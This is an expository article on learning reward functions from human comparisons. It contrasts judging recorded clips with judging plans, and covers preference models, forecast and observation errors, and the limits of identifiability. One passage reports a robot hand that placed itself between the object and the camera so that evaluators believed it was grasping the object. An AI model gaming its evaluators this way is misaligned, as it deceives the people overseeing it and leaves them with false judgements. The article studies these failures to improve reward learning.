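# Comparing plans or comparing trajectories: how the form of human feedback changes reward learning

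## Comparing plans and comparing what happened

In reward learning from human preferences, people set an artificial agent's goal by choosing between options instead of writing a formula. It is a form of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. The options can be recordings of things the agent has already done or plans for things it might do next. In both cases the person judges one option better than another, and much the same statistics can process the answers. But the two kinds of comparison require different knowledge to answer well, and people can be expected to make different mistakes in each.

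The basic terms come from reinforcement learning, and *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) explains them compactly. An agent interacts with an environment over a series of timesteps. At each step it receives an observation, such as a camera image, and takes an action, such as a motor movement or a keystroke. The agent's policy is the rule that turns the history so far into probabilities for the next action. Running a policy produces a trajectory, which is a sequence of observations and actions. Normally a programmer also supplies a reward function, which assigns a number to each step, and the learning algorithm adjusts the policy to maximize the average total reward.

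For many tasks, nobody knows how to write a reward function. A robot that scrambles eggs would need a reward computed from its own sensors, and a rough approximation tends to produce behaviour that scores well without scrambling the eggs. A reward model can be used instead. It is a function that a learning algorithm fits to human judgements and then uses as the reward. Leike and colleagues base their case for reward modelling on the assumption that, for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing the behaviour that leads to it. People who judge outcomes also don't have to solve the credit assignment problem, which is working out which earlier actions caused a result. This argument applies to people who look at outcomes, whereas someone who judges a plan has to reason from actions to results, which is a good part of the work that reward modelling was supposed to spare the user.

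### Training on pairs of clips

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes the standard method for learning from recordings and applies it to Atari games and simulated robots. The method uses two neural networks, a policy $\pi$ and a reward model $\hat r$ that takes an observation and an action and returns a number. Three processes run in parallel, each using output from another.

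The agent's policy interacts with the environment and generates trajectories, and a conventional reinforcement learning algorithm updates the policy to increase the sum of the predicted rewards $\hat r(o_t, a_t)$. The agent never receives the true reward of the task. To keep it hidden, Christiano and colleagues blacked out the score display in the Atari games. They also removed the rule that ends an episode when a robot falls over, because such an ending gives the agent information about the goal.

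Meanwhile the software cuts short stretches out of these trajectories and sends them in pairs to an evaluator, the person who answers the comparison questions. Such a stretch is a trajectory segment,

$$\sigma = \big((o_0,a_0),(o_1,a_1),\dots,(o_{k-1},a_{k-1})\big),$$

and the evaluator sees it as a film clip of 1 to 2 seconds. There are four possible answers: the left clip is better, the right clip is better, they tie, or "can't tell". Contractors needed 3 to 5 seconds for the average pair. Each usable answer goes into a database as a triple $(\sigma^1,\sigma^2,\mu)$, where $\mu$ puts all its weight on the preferred clip, or half on each after a tie. The "can't tell" answers drop out. To decide which pairs are worth a person's time, Christiano and colleagues train several reward models at once, draw about ten times as many candidate pairs as they need, and send off the ones on which the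 models disagree most. They call this a crude approximation and report that on some tasks it did harm.

The instructions deliberately limited the contractors to judging what had already happened in each clip. They were told to pick the clip "in which better things happen" and to "only decide on events you actually witness in the clip". For the Atari games, they were also told to ignore how the agent had got into its situation, so a clip got no credit for having more lives left or coming from a later level.

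The third process fits the reward model to the answers. Christiano and colleagues use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, in which the probability of preferring one option grows with the difference between the two options' scores. Here the score of a clip is its predicted reward summed over its timesteps:

$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t,a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t,a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(o^2_t,a^2_t)}.$$

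Equal scores give a probability of one half. If the first clip scores one point higher, the model predicts that the evaluator will choose it about 73% of the time; with a lead of three points the figure is about 95%. Elo ratings in chess work in a similar way, with a difference in rating standing for a probability of winning. Training then looks for the $\hat r$ that minimises the cross-entropy loss,

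$$\mathrm{loss}(\hat r) = -\sum_{(\sigma^1,\sigma^2,\mu)} \Big(\mu(1)\log \hat P[\sigma^1\succ\sigma^2] + \mu(2)\log \hat P[\sigma^2\succ\sigma^1]\Big),$$

which is small when the model gave high probability to the answers people actually gave. A prediction of 73% costs 0.31 if the evaluator agrees and 1.31 if she picks the other clip, so confident mistakes weigh most.

People choose the wrong clip at some constant rate even when one is plainly better. Christiano and colleagues therefore assume a 10% chance that any given answer is random, so the model never predicts a choice with more than 95% confidence. The formula uses only the difference between the clips' scores, so adding the same constant to the reward at every timestep doesn't change the predictions for clips of equal length. This means the comparisons don't determine the reward's zero point, and the software sets it by convention.

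The sum in the formula covers only the clip, so it has no term for what the evaluator expects to happen afterwards. If she prefers a clip because the robot seems about to do something good, the model will attribute her preference to the frames she saw.

With an updated $\hat r$, the agent continues training, reaches new situations, and generates new clips for comparison. This repetition is necessary because when Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start, the agents sometimes ended up with bizarre behaviour that satisfied only part of the true goal. The process takes little human time. *Learning from human preferences* (2017), OpenAI's account of the work, describes a simulated robot that learned a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took one evaluator less than an hour, while the policy went through roughly 70 hours of simulated experience.

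### Asking before anything happens

Alternatively, the agent can submit two plans, and the evaluator picks one before the agent acts. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2017), in *Approximately-Optimal Queries for Planning in Reward-Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, study a robot that has a finite list of reward functions its operator might hold, with a probability for each. The robot may ask one multiple-choice question with $k$ answers, and each answer can be a policy. The operator picks the policy worth most to her, and the robot then raises the probability of the reward functions under which that policy is the best of the $k$ options.

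Zhang and colleagues adapt an earlier result to show that no question with $k$ answers is more useful to the robot than the best question asking the operator to choose among $k$ policies. Each possible answer to any question would leave the robot with some new belief about the operator, and some policy would be best under that belief. If the robot instead asked the operator to choose among those $k$ policies, the choice would be just as useful to it.

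This seems to be a strong argument for comparing plans if the operator is certain of her preferences and of how to answer, as Zhang and colleagues openly assume. In practice, she must be able to tell what each policy would lead to. They doubt that people can do this when a policy covers every state the robot might reach, and they suggest that this may be why earlier work never asked operators to compare policies. Their robot therefore selects a question about policies, then replaces it with the closest question about short trajectories from the same starting point.

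A formula from Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, covers recordings and plans at once. They treat a person's feedback as a choice of one option $c$ from a set $\mathcal C$, and add a grounding function $\psi$ that turns each option into a probability distribution over trajectories $\xi$. The chance of choosing $c$ then depends on its expected reward:

$$P(c \mid r,\mathcal C) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\,\mathbb E_{\xi\sim\psi(c)}[r(\xi)]\big)}{\sum_{c'\in\mathcal C}\exp\big(\beta\,\mathbb E_{\xi\sim\psi(c')}[r(\xi)]\big)}.$$

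The number $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the better option. When the options are two recorded clips, $\psi$ returns each clip itself, and setting $\beta = 1$ gives the Bradley-Terry formula above. For a plan whose result is uncertain, $\psi(c)$ is a lottery (a set of possible outcomes with their probabilities), and the plan's score is the average reward over that lottery.

The formula has only one $\psi$, so a designer who uses it to fit a reward model to comparisons of plans implicitly makes the substantial assumption that the evaluator expected the same lottery that the learning algorithm uses. If she expected a plan to end differently, the algorithm will treat her false belief as evidence about her values.

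### From recordings to policies

Recordings and plans are the two ends of a range. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) classifies human feedback along nine dimensions, two of which separate recordings from plans. Target actuality is whether the feedback concerns behaviour the person has observed or behaviour that is only conceivable. Temporal granularity is how much behaviour the feedback covers, from a single state through segments and whole episodes to the agent's entire behaviour. The paper classes pairwise preferences as feedback on observed behaviour, and rules, demonstrations and imagined examples as feedback on hypothetical behaviour. Comparing plans is also pairwise, but it concerns behaviour that nobody has observed.

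| Format | What the evaluator sees | What the evaluator must predict |
|---|---|---|
| Realised trajectory | A recording of what the agent did in its environment or training simulator | Nothing inside the recording; what came after it, if that matters |
| Simulated trajectory | Events generated by a learned model of the world, without the agent having acted | Whether events would really go this way, and how typical this run is |
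| Written plan | A description of what the agent proposes to do | What the steps will lead to, with what probabilities, and whatever the text leaves out |
| Full policy | An action for every situation | Which situations will arise, how often, and what the actions will do in them |

The simulated robots of Christiano and colleagues belong in the top row because they really did act in their environment, which was a physics simulator. Here, a simulated trajectory means a machine's forecast. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) use such forecasts to train chatbots that advise customers. A language model simulates what happens after the customer follows the advice, and the evaluator gives feedback after seeing the result.

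A full policy is the most complete description of what an agent will do, but judging one requires the most prediction because it contains no outcomes. Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2023) propose a way around this in *Eliciting User Preferences for Personalized Multi-Objective Decision Making through Comparative Feedback*. They consider a person who cares about $k$ objectives, such as travel time and scenery, and weighs them in proportions the agent does not know. Their algorithms replace a policy with at most $k+1$ weighted trajectories, whose weighted average value on every objective equals the policy's expected value. The policy could produce each of these trajectories. The evaluator compares two such sets, seeing the trajectories and their odds instead of having to work them out from the policies. The odds come from a model of the environment, which Shao and colleagues assume is known. If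 the model is only an estimate, the comparison still depends on prediction, but the machine makes it instead of the evaluator.

Length matters as well as format. A recording of a complete journey and a 1.5-second clip from the middle of it are both realised trajectories, but the clip omits most of the journey, which is presumably why Christiano and colleagues told their contractors not to imagine the rest.

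### Forecast errors, observation errors and the plan-execution gap

A forecast error is a wrong judgement caused by a false belief about what a plan will lead to. The evaluator knows what she wants and is mistaken about which option will deliver it. Liang and colleagues give this a mathematical form. Write $EU(s)$ for the utility that a person can expect from the state of the world $s$ onwards. After talking to an AI system, she has some belief $b^H$ about that state. The foresight value of the conversation is what she expects to get out of it,

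$$\overrightarrow V = \mathbb E_{s\sim b^H}\big[EU(s)\big],$$

while the hindsight value replaces her belief with that of a world model, $P^W$:

$$\overleftarrow V = \mathbb E_{s\sim P^W}\big[EU(s)\big].$$

In one example, a customer needs a television with 8K resolution, and a chatbot falsely tells her that two sets have it. Because her belief $b^H$ is wrong, she rates the advice highly, even though neither set would give her the resolution she needs. The hindsight value does not depend on what she believes about the televisions, though a world model can also be wrong.

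An observation error is a wrong judgement caused by not seeing, or misreading, what happened. In the best-known case, from OpenAI's account of the 2017 work, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object put its hand between the object and the camera, so it only seemed to the evaluator to be grasping it. The evaluator was judging a genuine recording of a completed action, so skill at prediction would not have helped. OpenAI drew thick white lines into the scene so that people could judge depth.

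Missing information does not have to cause an error. In the pendulum task of Christiano and colleagues, the pendulum was often off the side of the screen, so the instructions warned contractors to expect many "can't tell" answers. Those pairs took some time but put no errors into the reward model. Christiano and colleagues also removed a penalty for large torques (turning forces at the joints) from the robot tasks, because a person watching the film cannot see a torque directly. Missing information is dangerous in cases like the robot hand, where the evaluator did not know there was something she could not see.

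The plan-execution gap is the difference between the plan an evaluator approved and what the agent then did. It can occur even if she correctly forecast the results of the plan she read. Some gaps are accidental, as when a road turns out to be closed, and others result from the system's design. The robot described by Zhang and colleagues treats the operator's answer as evidence about her reward function. It can then follow whichever policy is best under its updated belief, even one that was not among the choices. An answer about plans can therefore serve as permission or as information, and an operator who believes she is giving permission may be surprised by what the robot does. An evaluator who judges a recording sees what the agent actually did, so this gap does not arise, although a policy trained on her answer may still do something new later.

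The feedback format does not fully determine which of these errors an evaluator makes. An evaluator who judges a clip by where it seems to be heading is making a forecast, whatever the instructions say, and that forecast can be wrong.

### Two routes

A small example makes the difference between single outcomes and averages concrete. A commuter can take route A, which always takes 10 minutes, or route B, which takes 5 minutes with probability 0.7 and 30 minutes with probability 0.3. The average for B is

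$$0.7\times 5 + 0.3\times 30 = 12.5 \text{ minutes},$$

so for someone who cares only about average travel time, A is better by two and a half minutes.

Now suppose an evaluator sees pairs of recorded trips, one from each route, and picks the one that went better. She sees everything and makes no mistakes. B took 5 minutes on 70% of the days, beating A's 10, so it wins 70% of the comparisons even though it is slower on average. Each comparison records only which trip was faster, so a gain of 5 minutes counts as much as a loss of 20.

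Shao and colleagues also argue that comparing trajectories one against one cannot settle which policy a person prefers. Their example compares a policy that yields either good or bad trajectories at random with one that always yields mediocre ones. In their travel example, a drive to the airport takes 40 minutes nine times in ten and 3 hours otherwise, while the subway always takes one hour. The drive wins most single comparisons and is also faster on average, at 54 minutes. The numbers for A and B, by contrast, are chosen so that the option that wins most single comparisons is worse on average.

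Whether B's 70% win rate misleads the agent depends on what the learning algorithm scores. If it keeps one score per route and fits the Bradley-Terry model to the wins, B's score will end up above A's by $\ln(0.7/0.3)\approx 0.85$, and an agent that maximises the score will take B every day. But the reward model of Christiano and colleagues scores each step of what happened, rather than routes or policies. Such a model can learn from the same comparisons that time on the road is bad, with a penalty of, say, one point per minute. Route A then gets $-10$ on every trip and route B gets $-12.5$ on average. Reinforcement learning maximises expected total reward, so the agent learns to take A without the evaluator having to think about probabilities.

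It can do this, but the comparisons do not guarantee it. Her answers show that she prefers 5 minutes to 10 and 10 minutes to 30. On a scale where the 30-minute trip is worth 0 and the 5-minute trip is worth 1, the model will choose route A only if it assigns the 10-minute trip a value above 0.7. If each extra minute lowers the value by the same amount, the 10-minute trip is worth 0.8. A model that assigned it 0.6 would rank every pair of trips correctly but still choose route B.

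If the agent instead submits the two routes as plans with the odds written out, the evaluator can weigh each outcome by its probability, and she will pick A if she cares about the average. If she sees only the names of the routes, she has to estimate the odds herself. The two routes have the same average when B's chance of a slow trip is 0.2, so an evaluator who cares about the average but thinks B is slow one day in ten will choose B. Her choice will look exactly like that of someone who knows the true odds and enjoys the gamble.

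## Theory: what each comparison reveals when the evaluator is fully informed

An evaluator who knows the true odds on route B won't choose it by mistake. If she also knows exactly what she wants and answers truthfully, the two formats can differ only in how much the agent learns from her answers, which depends on how many questions it can ask.

### The value of a single question

For a robot that may ask one question with $k$ answers, Zhang and colleagues rate each possible question $q$ by its expected posterior utility, which is the average value of the policy the robot would follow after hearing the answer:

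$$EPU(q)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}P(\text{answer } i)\;\max_\pi \mathbb E\big[V_r(\pi)\mid \text{answer } i\big].$$

Here $V_r(\pi)$ is the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ if $r$ is the operator's true reward function. Subtracting the value of the best policy the robot could choose without asking gives the question's expected value of information.

A robot car's passenger is heading either for a meeting that starts in 10 minutes or for a train that leaves in 5. The car assigns each a probability of 0.5, and arriving on time is worth 1 and arriving late 0. Route A takes 10 minutes, so it is worth 1 for the meeting and 0 for the train. Route B takes 5 minutes on 70% of days, so it is worth 0.7 in both cases. Without asking, the car should take B, since A is worth only 0.5 on average. If it asks the passenger to choose a route, it will take A to the meeting and B to the train, for an average of 0.85,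 so the question is worth 0.15. If route A took only 4 minutes, it would be the best route to either destination. Asking where the passenger was going would then be worth nothing, even though the answer would remove all of the car's uncertainty about the destination.

With this measure, the theorem mentioned earlier, that no question with $k$ answers is more useful than the best choice among $k$ policies, takes one line to prove. Let $q$ be the best question of any kind, $\pi_i$ the policy that the robot would follow after answer $i$, and $p(r)$ the probability that the robot gives to reward function $r$ beforehand. If the operator's reward function is $r$, question $q$ leads the robot to one of these policies, $\pi_{i(r)}$. An operator who chooses directly among the $k$ policies can still pick that one, or a better one if the list contains it, so

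$$\sum_r p(r)\max_i V_r(\pi_i)\;\ge\;\sum_r p(r)\,V_r(\pi_{i(r)})=EPU(q).$$

The robot cannot do worse by reconsidering its policy after her choice. Since $q$ was already the best possible question, the two questions must be equally good. The theorem is a special case of a result about decisions in general, which Cohn, Singh and Durfee (2014) proved in *Characterizing EVOI-Sufficient k-Response Query Sets in Decision Problems*.

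The theorem depends on the number of possible answers, $k$, and not on how hard it is to choose between them, so comparing two 1.5-second clips and comparing two complete policies both have $k=2$. The theorem also allows both kinds of comparison to be equally informative. In a deterministic environment, a fixed policy produces exactly one trajectory from a given start, so comparing two complete trajectories is the same as comparing two policies. Comparing policies can be more informative when the environment is random or when the trajectories are too short to show where the policies differ.

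### Choosing which policies to offer

The number of possible policies grows exponentially with the number of states, so the robot can't search every set of $k$ policies. Zhang and colleagues instead build the set greedily, starting with the best policy under the robot's current beliefs and repeatedly adding the policy that most increases the left-hand side of the inequality above. A new policy adds value only under reward functions for which it beats every policy already in the set. To find the next policy to add, the robot solves a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. In the worst case, the solving time grows combinatorially with the number of candidate reward functions.

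The resulting question achieves at least a fraction

$$1-\left(\frac{k-1}{k}\right)^k$$

of the best possible expected posterior utility. The guarantee comes from Viappiani and Boutilier (2010), who showed in *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets* that the problem is submodular, which means that an extra option adds less the more options are already there. As a result, each step closes at least $1/k$ of the remaining gap to the best set. With $k=2$, at most half of the gap remains after one step and a quarter after two, so the fraction is 0.75. It is 0.70 for $k=3$ and falls towards 0.63 for large $k$.

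This guarantee is weaker than it sounds because the fraction applies to total utility, much of which may be available without asking a question. In the car example, 75% of 0.85 is 0.64, which is less than the 0.7 the car gets by taking B without asking, so the bound alone would not rule out a worthless question. The greedy method does find the best question there, by starting with B and adding A.

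Zhang and colleagues therefore also tested the method on a simulated robot that collected rocks while moving north across a grid of 5 by 30 squares. On 5% of moves, it went in a random northerly direction. The robot had ten equally likely reward functions, each rewarding a different group of rocks and penalizing all others by 1, and it could ask one question with two possible answers. The greedy question was worth about as much as the optimal one and took far less time to compute. It was always worth more than the best of 10 randomly sampled questions. It was also worth more than the best of 50 when one reward function gave 5 points for each wanted rock and the rest gave 1, because the random samples seldom included the policy that collected the few valuable rocks.

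### From policies back to trajectories

The operator sees short trajectories instead of these policies, because even on the rock grid a policy specifies a move for each of 150 squares. The robot looks for the trajectory question whose answer best predicts how she would have answered the policy question. Zhang and colleagues measure this by conditional entropy, which is the uncertainty that remains about her answer to the policy question once she has answered the trajectory question. If it is zero, the trajectory question can fully replace the policy question.

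These trajectories differ greatly from the clips that Christiano and colleagues showed their contractors. The robot generates the trajectories from a model of its environment, which Zhang and colleagues assume it knows, so they show events that never happened. The clips needed no such model. The trajectories also all start from the same state and have the same length, four steps on the rock grid, while the clips could begin in quite different situations.

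Zhang and colleagues also assume a different rule for answering, in which the operator picks the trajectory most similar to what she would do herself, measured by the distance between the positions at each step. They don't have her add up the rewards because a good four-step trajectory may collect none if it is heading for a distant rock. Her answer can therefore depend on what she expects to happen after the trajectory ends, so in effect she is comparing the beginnings of two plans. Christiano and colleagues told their contractors to ignore what would happen after the trajectory ended.

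How much information was lost by asking about trajectories instead of policies depended on the task. On the rock grid, Zhang and colleagues used 5 or 10 reward functions, 2 to 8 options per question and 40 trials per setting. They compared their trajectory questions with two earlier methods, one that chooses the question expected to change the robot's beliefs most and another that chooses trajectories far apart from each other. With two options, the new questions were worth more than those from either method, especially when the stakes were higher under some reward functions than others. This advantage shrank with more options. With 10 reward functions and 8 options, every kind of trajectory question fell further behind the policy question, because eight short trajectories from one square can hardly represent eight policies.

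In a driving simulation with five possible types of driver, including one who avoids other cars and one who tries to hit them, comparing two trajectories worked as well as comparing two policies. The most important thing to learn was whether the driver wanted a collision, and a few steps were enough to show that. No people took part in either experiment, and the robot always knew exactly how its operator would choose an answer. The results measure how much information the answers contain, but not whether people could give them.

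The choice of method matters less as the number of questions grows. Zhang and colleagues report that once the number of questions approached the number of candidate reward functions, every method except random questioning found the true one. That works for a short list of candidates, but if the reward could be any function, two different functions may predict the same answer to every question of a given type, and asking more questions of that type won't distinguish them.

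### What unlimited answers leave unknown

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out which reward functions remain possible after infinitely many answers. If all of these functions have the same best policies, the remaining ambiguity is harmless. Otherwise, the agent may do the wrong thing however much data it collects.

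The two routes show how this can happen. Suppose one reward function scores a trip of $t$ minutes as $-t$, and another scores it as $-\log t$, using the natural logarithm. Both give shorter trips higher scores, so an evaluator who never makes a mistake will answer every comparison of two trips in the same way under either function. But the averages differ:

| Score for a trip of $t$ minutes | Route A | Route B | Better route |
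|---|---|---|---|
| $-t$ | $-10$ | $-12.5$ | A |
| $-\log t$ | $-2.30$ | $-2.15$ | B |

Lengthening a trip from 10 minutes to 30 lowers the reward 4 times as much as lengthening it from 5 to 10 under $-t$, but only about 1.6 times as much under the logarithm. A small chance of a very long trip therefore matters less under the logarithm.

On the scale used earlier, where the 30-minute trip is worth 0 and the 5-minute trip is worth 1, a 10-minute trip is worth 0.8 under $-t$ and 0.61 under $-\log t$. Jeon and colleagues point out that each choice by a perfectly reliable person gives an inequality that the reward function must satisfy. Comparisons of single trips show only that the 10-minute trip is worth between 0 and 1. If an informed evaluator picks plan A over plan B, the 10-minute trip must be worth at least 0.7. From that one choice, the agent can rule out $-\log t$ and determine which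 route to take. It could do neither from comparisons of recorded trips, even with an unlimited number of faultless ones.

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) contains a similar proof. In its example, a safe action always earns 0, while a risky action earns $-10$ half the time and some positive amount $r_{win}$ otherwise. A faultless evaluator who compares outcomes will prefer winning to safety and safety to losing whatever $r_{win}$ is, so her preferences don't show which action is better. The risky action is better only if $r_{win}$ is above 10. The paper also considers evaluators who judge by regret, meaning how far the agent's decisions fell short of the best available. Such an evaluator tends to favour the right action even when it turned out badly. To judge a recording this way, she needs to know the odds, much as she would if she were judging a plan.

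### Learning from mistakes

Evaluators do make mistakes, and these can supply the missing information. In the Bradley-Terry model, a mistake is less likely the further apart the two scores are, so the frequency of mistakes shows how strong each preference is. To compare the two scoring rules, it helps to divide $-t$ by 5. This doesn't change which route is better, but it gives realistic error rates. The rules then predict that the evaluator will choose the shorter trip this often:

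| Pair of trips | Score $-t/5$ | Score $-\log t$ |
|---|---|---|
| 5 against 10 minutes | 73% | 67% |
| 10 against 30 minutes | 98% | 75% |
| 5 against 30 minutes | 99% | 86% |

Asking the evaluator to compare the 10-minute and 30-minute trips twenty times would usually show which rule is right. If the agent doesn't know how reliable the evaluator is, it can compare the log odds of the evaluator's choices for different pairs. The log odds of preferring 10 minutes to 30 are 0.8 times those of preferring 5 to 30 under $-t/5$, and 0.61 times under $-\log t$. These ratios match the earlier values for the 10-minute trip. A fallible evaluator can therefore reveal by comparing recorded trips what a faultless one could reveal only by comparing gambles.

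Skalse and colleagues prove this in general. If the noise follows the Bradley-Terry model with known reliability $\beta$, unlimited comparisons of trajectory fragments (their term for segments) fix the reward of every transition that can occur. A transition is a move from state $s$ to state $s'$ by action $a$. Their proof compares a fragment consisting of one transition with an empty fragment, whose total reward is zero. If $P$ is the probability that the evaluator prefers the transition, then

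$$R(s,a,s')=\frac1\beta\log\frac{P}{1-P}.$$

They warn that the result depends heavily on the form of the noise and on having infinite data. Many other kinds of mistake carry no information about the strength of a preference. Suppose an evaluator minds every minute equally but presses the wrong button 5% of the time, so she chooses the shorter trip 95% of the time for all three pairs. If the agent asks about each pair equally often and fits an ordinary Bradley-Terry model, it will place the 10-minute trip halfway between the other two, at 0.5. That is below 0.7, so the agent will take route B, although the evaluator would be better off with A.

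If the agent allowed for random answers, as Christiano and colleagues did, it would no longer treat the slips as a sign of weak preferences, but it would again know only how the evaluator ranks the trips. Recordings can replace an informed comparison of plans only if evaluators make the right kind of mistakes, and there is no general reason to expect that they will.

### The exact invariances

For most kinds of question, Skalse and colleagues can say precisely which changes to a reward function leave every answer the same. One is positive scaling, which multiplies all rewards by the same positive number. Another is potential shaping, which assigns a number $\Phi(s)$ to every state and adds

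$$\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. The discount factor $\gamma$, which is between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. Over a complete trajectory, these additions cancel except for $-\Phi(s_0)$, where $s_0$ is the starting state. If $\Phi$ is the same for all starting states, every trajectory's total changes by the same amount and no comparison between them changes. A reward for reaching a goal can be paid out in instalments along the way, for example, without affecting which trajectory is best.

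| Unlimited comparisons of | What they leave undetermined | Enough to find the best policy in the same environment? |
|---|---|---|
| Fragments, Bradley-Terry noise | Rewards of impossible transitions | Yes |
| Complete trajectories, Bradley-Terry noise | Potential shaping with equal $\Phi$ at all starting states; rewards of unreachable transitions | Yes |
| Fragments, no mistakes | At least positive scaling and rewards of impossible transitions; in some environments, any change that keeps zero rewards at zero and preserves the order of the rest | Not always |
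| Complete trajectories, no mistakes | At least the same potential shaping, positive scaling and rewards of unreachable transitions; sometimes more | Not always |
| Lotteries over complete trajectories, no mistakes | The same potential shaping, positive scaling and rewards of unreachable transitions, and nothing else | Yes |

The two rows marked "not always" give only bounds because the remaining ambiguity depends on the environment. In some environments, faultless comparisons reveal how strong a preference is. Skalse and colleagues give an example with two actions, where taking one once is exactly as good as taking the other twice, which fixes the ratio between their rewards. In other environments no such combination exists, and comparisons reveal only the order of preference.

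The row for lotteries follows from a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which says that a person's choices between gambles determine her utilities up to positive scaling and the addition of a constant. An agent could measure the value of a 10-minute trip by offering the evaluator a choice between that trip and a gamble on a 5- or 30-minute trip, then adjusting the odds until she was indifferent. She would be indifferent at an 80% chance of the 5-minute trip under $-t$, and at a 61% chance under $-\log t$.

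The strong result for noisy fragments assumes comparisons between fragments of different lengths, including empty ones. Christiano and colleagues used clips of equal length, which did not determine the reward's zero point. The zero point matters when trips can vary in length. A reward function that gives $-1$ for every minute on the road and one that gives $+1$ both predict indifference between any two 1-minute clips of driving, but an agent that learned the second would take the slowest route it could find. A single comparison of complete trips of different lengths would rule out the second function. Skalse and colleagues leave the effect of limits on fragment length to future work.

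### When the odds change

The lotteries in the table can have any odds, whereas the policies available in one environment come with the odds that the environment gives them. This makes comparisons of policies less informative than comparisons of lotteries. Suppose the two possible outcomes of route B are really worth $-5$ and $-30$, but the agent has learned $-9.5$ and $-19.5$. The average is $-12.5$ in both cases, because

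$$0.7\times 9.5+0.3\times 19.5=12.5.$$

As long as B is slow on 30% of days, the mistake doesn't affect the value of any policy or the answer to any question about policies. If roadworks end and B is slow on only 10% of days, its true average improves to $-7.5$, and the agent should switch from A to B. Under the learned rewards, however, B's average is $-10.5$, so the agent stays on A.

Skalse and colleagues call this kind of change $S'$-redistribution. They show that if the evaluator's answers can't reveal it, the learned rewards have no guarantee for any action whose outcome probabilities later change. Zhang and colleagues' theorem doesn't conflict with this, because expected posterior utility measures a question's usefulness in the robot's current environment. If the evaluator's mistakes followed the Bradley-Terry model, comparisons of recorded trips would expose the error by revealing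 the values of the two outcomes separately.

Skalse and colleagues suggest combining answers from several environments. With recordings, the agent has to act in each environment, but with plans it can ask which route the evaluator would take if B were slow one day in ten.

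## Theory: wrong forecasts and hidden facts

A commuter who thinks that route B is slow only one day in ten expects it to take

$$0.9\times 5+0.1\times 30=7.5\text{ minutes},$$

compared with 10 minutes for route A, so she picks B. She minds every minute equally and reasons correctly, but B is really slow three days in ten.

A learning algorithm that uses the true odds, and assumes that she did too, will infer the wrong reward from her answer. At those odds, B is worth 0.7 on the earlier scale from 0 (a 30-minute trip) to 1 (a 5-minute trip), so the algorithm will infer that a 10-minute trip is worth less than 0.7 to her. It will then rule out $-t$, which is how she really scores trips, and keep $-\log t$.

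The mistake will affect later choices too. If B closes and a new route takes 5 minutes with probability 0.65 and 30 minutes otherwise, an agent that uses $-\log t$ will choose the new route over A, even though it averages 13.75 minutes. If the algorithm had used her estimate of 0.9 for B's chance of being fast, it would have correctly inferred only that a 10-minute trip is worth less than 0.9 to her.

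### Forecasts in short clips

False beliefs can affect comparisons of recordings too, if the evaluator judges a short clip partly by where it seems to lead. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, give the example of someone comparing two stretches of a chess game. Even if she only cares about winning, she will often prefer the one where the agent captures the opposing queen, because she expects the capture to help it win. They also point out that the reward models of Christiano and colleagues gave reward for events that had yet to happen, although the instructions ruled out such forecasts.

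What an algorithm learns from such choices depends on how it assumes the evaluator scores a clip. Marklund and Van Roy compare three possible scores, each of which can go into the Bradley-Terry formula. The partial return is the sum that Christiano and colleagues use:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t).$$

Knox and colleagues, in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose regret instead, and found that it predicted people's choices better. Marklund and Van Roy reverse its sign and call it the cumulative advantage:

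$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\Delta_*(s_t,a_t),\qquad \Delta_*(s,a)=Q_*(s,a)-V_*(s).$$

Here $V_*(s)$ is the total reward an agent can expect from state $s$ onwards if it acts optimally, and $Q_*(s,a)$ is the total if it takes action $a$ first and then acts optimally. The advantage is zero for the best action and negative for any worse one.

Marklund and Van Roy themselves favour the bootstrapped return, which adds the evaluator's forecast to the rewards in the clip:

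$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t)+V(s_T).$$

The function $V$ is what she expects to follow from the clip's last state, and her expectations may be wrong.

### A wrong belief about the map

In Marklund and Van Roy's main example, a robot on a grid should reach a treasure as quickly as possible. The evaluator wrongly believes that the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving at the left edge reappears at the right.

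A single row of seven squares is enough to show the effect. The treasure is on square 7, the robot starts on square 2, and each step costs 1 point until it reaches the treasure. In clip A the robot takes one step left, to square 1. In clip B it takes two steps right, to square 4. The treasure is really six steps from square 1, but the evaluator thinks it is one step away. From square 4, the shortest way takes three steps on either map. Leaving out the value of the treasure, which is the same in every case, the scores are:

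| Score | Clip A | Clip B | Preferred clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | $-1$ | $-2$ | A |
| Cumulative advantage, true map | $-2$ | $0$ | B |
| Cumulative advantage, wrap-around map | $0$ | $-3$ | A |
| Bootstrapped return, true map | $-7$ | $-5$ | B |
| Bootstrapped return, wrap-around map | $-2$ | $-5$ | A |

An evaluator who knows the true map would probably choose B, because it brings the robot closer to the treasure. The partial return predicts the opposite, because B contains more steps. On any given map, the bootstrapped return and the cumulative advantage favor the same clip by the same margin. Both clips start on square 2 and nothing here is random, so the cumulative advantage equals the bootstrapped return minus the value of the starting square. The important difference is in what the algorithm infers.

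If the algorithm assumes cumulative advantage, it first estimates the advantage of each action and then looks for rewards that would produce those advantages on the true map. The evaluator's choices imply that moving left is the best action even from square 1. On the true map, that move pushes the robot against a wall, so it could only be the best action if the evaluator liked the robot being there. The algorithm will therefore wrongly infer a reward at the left edge.

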